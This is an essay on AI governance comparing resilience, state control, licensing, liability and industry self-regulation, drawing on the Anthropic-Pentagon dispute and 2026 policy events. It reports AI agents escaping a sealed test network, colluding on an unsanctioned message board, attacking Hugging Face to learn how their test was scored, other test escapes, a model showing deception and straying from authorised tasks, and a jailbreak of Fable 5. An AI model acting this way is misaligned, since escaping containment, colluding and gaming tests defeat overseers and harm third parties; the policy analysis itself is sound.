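Narayanan and Kapoor propose "resilience" as an alternative to non-proliferation. Resilience means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage and speed recovery. They think non-proliferation is unenforceable because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think it would make society more fragile. If governments restricted AI to a few suppliers, a flaw in one company's model could affect everyone who relied on it.

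The practical mechanism depends on the diffusion lag. A leading developer produces a model with a dangerous ability and lets defenders use it before anyone else. They look for weaknesses in the systems they are responsible for and repair them. By the time attackers have a comparable model, there is less left to attack. This succeeds for a particular weakness if

time to find it + time to repair it + time to install the repair < diffusion lag

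The lag applies to the whole sum, so faster searching helps little if repairs take a year. The formula also implies that adaptation needs some control of access. Defenders get a head start only because the developer withholds the model from everyone else, and chip controls lengthen it if they slow down the next developer. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point about export controls, writing that the policy question is what to do with the time gained.

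Their own answer is to improve existing institutions, such as the international bodies that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications, and the American regulator of food and medicines, all of which deal with things already in wide use. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends norms of responsible behaviour, under which companies would assess risks and countries would answer for what their companies do. This would keep space law's principle of state responsibility while abandoning attempts to restrict access to the technology. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

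Adaptation is more difficult when the danger comes from a government. Patel worked out what it would cost to have AI watch every surveillance camera in the United States:

annual cost = cameras × frames per camera per year × tokens per frame × price per token

Processing footage from 100 million cameras with an AI model would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the small units into which a model divides its input) per frame, and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. Patel says the price of a given level of AI capability falls tenfold each year, which would reduce the cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. These estimates exclude the cost of getting access to the cameras, many of which are presumably private.

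Leading companies could refuse to do this work, but Patel expects that by 2028 a government could use a freely available model instead. Software patches cannot protect citizens against that. He would rely on laws that limit what governments may do with AI, and on a shared political norm against using it to watch everyone.

### Cyber defence in 2026

Software security is the best test of adaptation so far, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its ability to find such flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could secure their own software.

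The public evidence on what Mythos Preview added is mixed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. But defenders mainly need to find flaws, and the model's advantage at finding them is harder to establish.

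Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that spending on searching for flaws also rose sharply in this period, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

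Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this work is that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Both save time for the people who check its reports. The start-up AISLE, however, claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, but if AISLE is right, the defenders' head start was shorter than it appeared.

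Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and the more flaws defenders find, the more it matters which they repair first. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to repair first. However, Epoch AI's figures do not show how many of the discovered flaws their owners have repaired. Glasswing is therefore better evidence that a head start helps defenders find flaws than that it gives them time to repair them.

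The head start gave people about two months to repair their software before models like Mythos Preview became generally available. On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing's partners received Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public did not get everything the partners had.

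A rise in recorded flaws can also mean more attacks. If attackers consistently exploit one in every hundred recorded flaws, doubling the number of recorded flaws from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number exploited from 100 to 200. The number of attacks also depends heavily on how soon owners install the repairs, because attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published.

Epoch AI expects that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, software owners would have to install patches much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

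### Harm that nobody can repair afterwards

The main objection to adaptation is that some harms cannot be undone. A company that misses a flaw can usually repair it after an attack and restore its data, but people killed by an engineered pandemic cannot be brought back. Society can learn from many small failures, but relying on this is a poor policy where a single failure could kill millions. Biological weapons are among the misuses that Gibbons fears from the public release of powerful models.

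Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was uncertain whether AI gave unskilled people real help with such weapons. They also pointed out that a country with more physics PhDs can build weapons more easily, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons. The comparison is not very persuasive, because a doctorate takes years of work alongside supervisors and colleagues who might notice something wrong, while a published model is immediately available to anyone, including people who have no such colleagues.

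A better reply is that a model can supply only information. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, work with them and release the result, and defenders can act at each physical step. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, and health services can watch for unusual outbreaks. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production would limit the spread of a disease whether it was natural or released deliberately, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if no attack came.

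This reply partly concedes the point to supporters of input control, because refusing to sell DNA to a suspicious customer is also denial, applied to a physical product instead of a model. The approach also takes much longer than repairing software. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a country would need years to improve the air in its schools and hospitals. A diffusion lag of a few months might be enough for a well-staffed software company but would be far too short for that work. Until those defences exist, the developer's decision about whom to give the model to matters much more.

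Governments would also have to pay for the defences before anything had gone wrong. Like several of the works Hatz reviewed, the *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval's translation notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Reports that advanced models had got out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet caused alarm in Washington, but the essay says such incidents are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for oversight because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. Better ventilation and vaccine factories need the same political support as a treaty on chips, and probably more public money.

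## The view that the state should bring the firms under its command

A developer's choice of who may use its model could affect public safety and the outcome of a war. Some writers doubt that any government would leave that choice to a company's managers. They argue that if a private capability can decide wars, the state has to own the company, direct it, or absorb its work into a government project. This would restore two of the conditions behind nuclear governance: few owners, and a state that answers for each of them.

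### If a private capability could decide a war

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the case bluntly in *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson took up the comparison and imagined a private company that had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military. The United States, he wrote, "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026).

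Thompson argues that international law binds a state only as far as somebody can enforce it, and that a few capabilities change what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. If AI is a capability of that kind, no government will let a company's terms of service limit its use of AI. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) describes this as an account of how states behave, not an endorsement of the Pentagon's conduct. In a follow-up, which Ray Data Co's *Technological Scale and Government Control* (2026) summarises, Thompson accepts that the government is only one of the AI companies' many customers, but he expects it to use coercion if its buying power is not enough.

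The argument depends on how powerful AI is. If a slightly worse model can do most of the same tasks, as Horowitz and Kahn believe, a government can buy from another supplier. A prediction that states will take control is also not evidence that they would use it well.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about what a company might do to a state. The leading developers are now within a few months of each other. That gap could become much more important if AI speeds up AI research, because

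lead in capability = lead in time × speed of progress

If AI research became ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace. Police and armed forces might then depend on that company's AI for protection against the same AI. If the company had trained the model to serve its chief executive, the AI systems working for the government would in effect be double agents. Or the company could keep the model to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the American military.

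Cotra is considering two rules for companies and does not propose state ownership. Companies would have to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone, and they would have to train models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check both. The sales rule conflicts with the head start for defenders described above, since it would have prevented the developer from reserving Mythos Preview for selected organisations. Cotra thinks keeping several companies level with each other creates a similar difficulty, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work.

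### From reporting duties to seizure

Through soft nationalisation, a government can gradually gain a good deal of control over a firm's decisions while the firm stays privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of measures.

| Instrument | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
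| Reporting duty | Information about tests and large computing clusters | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Priority order | First call on a company's products | The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Classified work | Models that run inside secure networks | Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users |
| Equity stake | Part-ownership, and possibly a say in decisions | The federal stake in the chipmaker Intel |
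| Government-owned, contractor-operated project | Ownership of the plant and its product | The K-25 uranium plant |
| Seizure | Control of an existing company | President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952 |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president issue priority orders, which require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. It is less clear that the Act lets a president change the terms on which a company offers its product. Biden's order used the Act to obtain information.

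Seizing the firms would be legally difficult and extremely expensive. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman because Congress had not authorised him to take the steel mills, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports a CNBC interview in which the interviewer put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion. That is roughly fifty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, and Anthropic is only one of several leading developers.

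The Cairo Review therefore expects Washington to escalate in three stages. In the first, which it calls visibility, companies report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, and officials test models. In the second, conditional permission, the government gains a say over who may use a model or whether a company may release it. In the third, operational integration, companies develop some models in secret, and the government directs part of their computing capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. Outright nationalisation would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. A model with alarming new abilities, a large training run that officials missed, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough might push Washington further.

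The stages are more useful for classifying controls than for predicting when each will appear, because events have not followed this order neatly. Anthropic was supplying special models to national security users by March 2025, more than a year before the government made it withdraw its newest models in June 2026.

### The Manhattan Project's contractors

In a contractor-operated project, the state owns the plant and the product while a company supplies managers and engineers. Much of the Manhattan Project worked this way. Union Carbide ran the K-25 uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran a nearby plant that separated uranium isotopes with magnets. Du Pont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The University of California managed Los Alamos under contract. The Department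 of Energy still uses contractors to run most of its national laboratories.

Companies brought judgement as well as labour. Du Pont's engineers gave the first Hanford reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. When an unexpected by-product of fission stopped the reaction in 1944, the extra channels let the reactor reach full power.

A government AI project would start from a different position, because private companies already own the leading models. The government would have to buy or take them, or set up a separate project and compete with those companies for engineers and chips.

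Rebecca Gibbons notes in War on the Rocks that a commission reporting to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the next year. She points to a large difference between the two: nuclear-armed states guard their weapons against theft and accidental use, while AI companies distribute their models widely. State ownership would not change this unless the state also ended most of that distribution.

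State command would not keep a model inside its test environment either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a supposedly sealed network and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task. Government engineers working with the same models would face this problem too.

Gibbons also recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close to completing one. A government that starts a crash programme out of fear of a rival may be badly wrong about the rival's progress.

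### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of Thompson's argument. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, uses emails and sworn statements to describe what followed.

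Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, replied that the concerns were understandable but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

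Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a risk under two laws. Yet the next morning Hegseth's deputy for research, Emil Michael, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

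Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. One of the laws concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon had installed it, or see what military users asked it, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

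The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that it covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's use of the law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously his warning that an over-restricted model might shut down during a military operation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they held the definition depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

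The two rulings are easier to reconcile if we separate training a model from using it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought this stretched the word "manipulate" too far. If the majority is right, almost any developer that trains its own limits into a model could be a supply chain risk.

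For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bind the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

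On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's case (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

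So far Anthropic has kept control of what it sells, and neither it nor Judge Lin disputed that the Pentagon decides what it buys. The government tried to go further by cutting the company off from every military contractor, but a court stopped it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still completed a very large share offering in November.

Thompson was right that the government would use coercion. His larger claim, about a capability that decides wars, remains untested. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A government that thought Claude decisive and irreplaceable would hardly have dropped it. But the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, while the Pentagon was still calling the company a danger.

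### How China steers private companies

China gets much of what the Pentagon wanted without owning its leading AI companies. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. Officials can review a company's cybersecurity, require it to register its models, and influence who gets computing capacity. State-owned companies build large computing centres and bring private developers into national projects. Public buyers favour products that follow official standards.

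Beijing has reasons to stop short of taking over its AI developers. They need skilled researchers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a takeover could make all three harder to keep. A 2025 Chinese law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

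Beijing could take stronger measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if companies moved their computing abroad, if a model caused a disaster, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing and direct instructions before formal seizure. Its evidence comes largely from official plans and slogans, which show what Beijing intends more clearly than how companies respond. But the comparison suggests that ownership is a poor measure of control. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win in one court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the Chinese military.

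### Whether a state project would be safer

A single national project would give one government the power that Cotra fears a company could hold. Both uses that Anthropic refused are things a government would do, and one targets its own citizens. Gibbons's partial reply is that voters choose a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an unlawful order to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the head of an AI company has no democratic mandate and answers to investors.

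Some of those checks depend on people whom AI might replace. An officer can refuse an order, but an AI system doing the officer's job would refuse only if its developers had trained it to. A state project would therefore need Cotra's rule about obeying the law at least as much as a private company does. According to polling Gibbons cites, most Americans are already uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons.

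Officials may also lack the necessary technical skill. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon's whole justification for its actions against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum, which warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during combat. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had that kind of access. Using contractors, as at Hanford, would bring in people who understand the technology, but officials would then depend on advice they could not easily check, which is close to the problem they had with Anthropic.

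Skilled researchers might also leave. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised developer in China could lose its best people and fall behind despite privileged access to chips. In the United States, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, which suggests some sympathy for the company among researchers at its rivals, though signing a brief is much easier than resigning. A contractor-operated project could let researchers keep the same employer and similar pay. Those who left would still need large numbers of chips, which Washington could deny them more easily at home than abroad.

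Finally, rival governments may see a national project as a weapons programme. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Anthropic dispute, and the presence of the company's engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will put military needs above a company's safety commitments. American analysts often regard China's private developers as effectively nationalised. A supporter of state command could answer that a formal takeover would therefore change little, and would at least give foreign governments one responsible party to negotiate with.

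But foreign companies that fear Washington could cut off their access to American models have a reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot withdraw.

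## The view that private developers can be licensed, inspected and held liable

Governments already regulate many dangerous businesses that they do not own. Private companies run nuclear reactors, fly passengers and make medicines, and in each case a public authority decides who may operate and can stop a company that breaks the rules. Supporters of this approach see a leading AI developer as another such company.

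Their case depends on these companies being few and visible. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a small number of firms build frontier models, so a government can oversee them without first becoming much more capable itself. A company has an address, named directors and assets that a court can seize. If it turns away an inspector with a legal right to enter, the police can force entry, whereas the IAEA can only report a foreign government's refusal. A company can also challenge an order in court, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and this protects the public from officials as well as from companies.

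Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, would regulate AI companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly. When they began improving them through extra training in reasoning, many existing thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though these were plainly at the frontier. Rules for a company would cover everything it builds, including models that only its own staff use.

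### How each instrument binds a company

Licensing applies before any harm occurs, and a developer that needs a licence to release a model earns nothing from a very expensive product until it qualifies. Reactor operators and drug makers work under such licences. But a licence controls only the activity it covers, so a company that needs one to release a model can still use the model internally without one.

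Resident inspectors can see what happens inside a company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and federal examiners work inside the largest banks. Because they are present while staff make decisions, it is harder for the company to control what they see. But inspectors have little power on their own and depend on an authority that can fine the company or close the plant.

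Liability takes effect afterwards. Somebody who suffers harm sues, and under the ordinary rule of negligence has to show that the company did not take reasonable care. The prospect of paying should make the company careful in advance, to the extent of

expected cost to the company = chance of harm × chance of losing in court × damages it can actually pay

For AI, the weak point of liability is the company's ability to pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. Even if it were certain to lose in court, its expected cost would be $10 billion, while the expected damage to everyone else would be $50 billion. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article published before Anthropic's share offering, makes the same point about limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they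 invested. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if money can repair the harm. The article concludes that only licensing, testing beforehand and the power to halt an activity would work for a catastrophe.

Ball has different doubts about liability. Roughly half the money that American courts award for such injuries goes to lawyers and administration, and most cases are dismissed or settled, so they set few precedents. Victims also tend to sue whoever is richest, so if a small start-up built a careless product on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the obvious target. Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate people defrauded by their customers over the phone. But he thinks a developer should be liable for a model that escapes from the developer's own tests and harms strangers.

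Companies can also write standards and inspect one another while a public regulator waits to step in if they fail. The US nuclear industry has done this for almost half a century.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake without serious damage. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. Before the end of 1979 American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate reports of such near misses. Every company with a commercial reactor joined.

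About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks inspecting a plant, watching people work and reading their records. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn them in front of their peers, so a poor rating is usually embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only INPO members and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

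This pressure works largely because the NRC can fine a company or close its plant. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and its two top executives left in 1988.

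Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the others. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Bhardwaj applies the idea to AI companies and thinks they could copy the nuclear industry. If one company pushes ahead recklessly, its rivals may feel they have to follow. Events in 2026 give the comparison some support. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, members of Congress proposed rules for advanced AI developers in general, not just OpenAI.

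### What AI companies have in place

AI companies have some of the same arrangements, but no insurer or regulator links those arrangements together. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published guidance in May 2026 on reporting incidents and sharing information about them. However, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported in July that xAI, Elon Musk's company, was still outside the forum. Outsiders also grade the developers, and xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). A failing grade may have embarrassed them, but it does not raise a developer's costs as a bad INPO rating would, because no developer needs an insurer's consent to train a model.

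On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to which the auditors report. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, which makes it hard to compare the companies' results. The accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

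Auditors have much work to do before such reports would be informative. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

Competition makes peer inspection harder for AI companies than it was for utilities. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could study a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help win its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same people, and an engineer visiting a rival would see its most valuable secrets. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses this risk. Ball argues that a third party, public or private, should pass safety information between the companies.

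### Licensed private inspectors

Ball's 2025 proposal would create such third parties and put them under public control. A legislature would set up a commission to license technically skilled private bodies that are independent of the industry. A developer could choose one of these bodies, which would check it against published standards and audit it every year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

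Developers who choose which private body inspects them might choose the most lenient, so Ball adds a collective penalty. If the commission finds that a body has been negligent, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body certified immediately loses its protection from lawsuits. This gives careful companies a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. The threat would be less believable if one body certified most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose all those companies at once.

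Participation would depend on how much companies fear lawsuits. Developers that expect lenient courts or have few assets to lose would gain little by joining, and they are not necessarily the safest ones. Ball would let legislators limit the protection, for example to incidents with property damage below $500 million. Companies could then still be sued over the worst accidents, but they would have less reason to join.

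In April 2026, Ball argued in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that this was better than the kind of licensing that the Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines. He thought AI's risks were too varied for one licensing body, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it. In June, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reported that Ball was joining OpenAI, which gives him an interest in how AI companies are regulated.

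### Licensing without a law

That same month, the Trump administration began to decide which models could be released, although Congress had passed no licensing law. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers would give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was to write the details. The order calls this arrangement voluntary. Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have made it compulsory without a new law or some existing authority, and the order cited no such authority.

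The government soon used a different power to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that got it to identify weaknesses in software. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both models under export control, which required Anthropic to deny them to every foreign national, including those it employed. According to AI Central's *Reauthorized*, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

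Anthropic spent the next two weeks showing officials that the same trick worked on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. The commerce secretary withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. OpenAI had confirmed on 26 June that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

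*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both conclude that the administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but has not published it. Conner notes that it is therefore unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share a model with other governments.

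"Licensing" only partly describes this arrangement. Companies have waited for permission, which is the main feature of a licence, but nobody has published the conditions for getting it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that officials did not seem to know what would satisfy them, and predicted that they would therefore refuse every request. His prediction was too pessimistic, since Fable 5 came back and OpenAI's restricted release lasted only two weeks.

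De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines and someone accountable for the decision. The government need not reveal its methods to provide these. For decades, American export rules have stated which encryption key lengths and levels of computer performance require a licence, while officials kept their own tests classified.

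Delaying a release does not slow training or stop a developer from using the model internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes a warning that the gap between what companies have and what the public can use would steadily widen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face came from models that a release licence would not have covered, because OpenAI was still testing them. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and less to steal the answers.

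METR's work shows that outsiders can learn a lot about an AI accident within weeks. But METR has no legal power to demand records or order changes, and it investigated only after the attack. A resident inspector might have noticed the message board earlier, but OpenAI's own staff could see at least as much as an inspector and did not prevent the attack. Inspectors would have needed good monitoring software as well as access to the building.

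*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the system, to find weak points before other models do. These precautions are sensible, but the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of how well they work.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Ball would leave a developer fully liable in a case like this, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage. The court may have to decide how a careful developer would have contained its agents in July 2026. Other developers should now find it harder to call such an escape unforeseeable. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude reached other organisations'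 systems from a test environment, and Meta has also reported a testing incident.

California's suit is not yet evidence that liability makes developers more careful. OpenAI described its new precautions two days after the state sued, so most of them must already have been in place. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to them, but so may bad publicity and the threat of new laws.

### A model that OpenAI held back

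In late September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could browse the web and use apps by itself. IT-Online's *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (2026) reported that the company did not consider the model secure enough for public release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble sticking to authorised tasks.

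OpenAI gave up sales to meet its own safety standards, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But the decision came at an unusual moment, two months after the Hugging Face attack and in the same week as the White House accord. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and no outsider could have made it stop. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody knows whether a company would hold back a model if the problem took two years to fix and a rival was about to overtake it.

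Investors and creditors would make a long delay harder. According to the Common Dreams article, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. The company would owe that portion whether or not it had a new model to sell.

### What the proposals of late 2026 would add

On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei published five principles for a law that would bind all leading developers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe them. Companies would assess the risks of training a model, using it internally and releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an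 employee's. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

The remaining principle is that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation otherwise took six months, this would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and cut the pace by a quarter to a third. The effect would be smaller if researchers could make good progress with older models in the meantime. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 and 60 days suggests how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to do the same.

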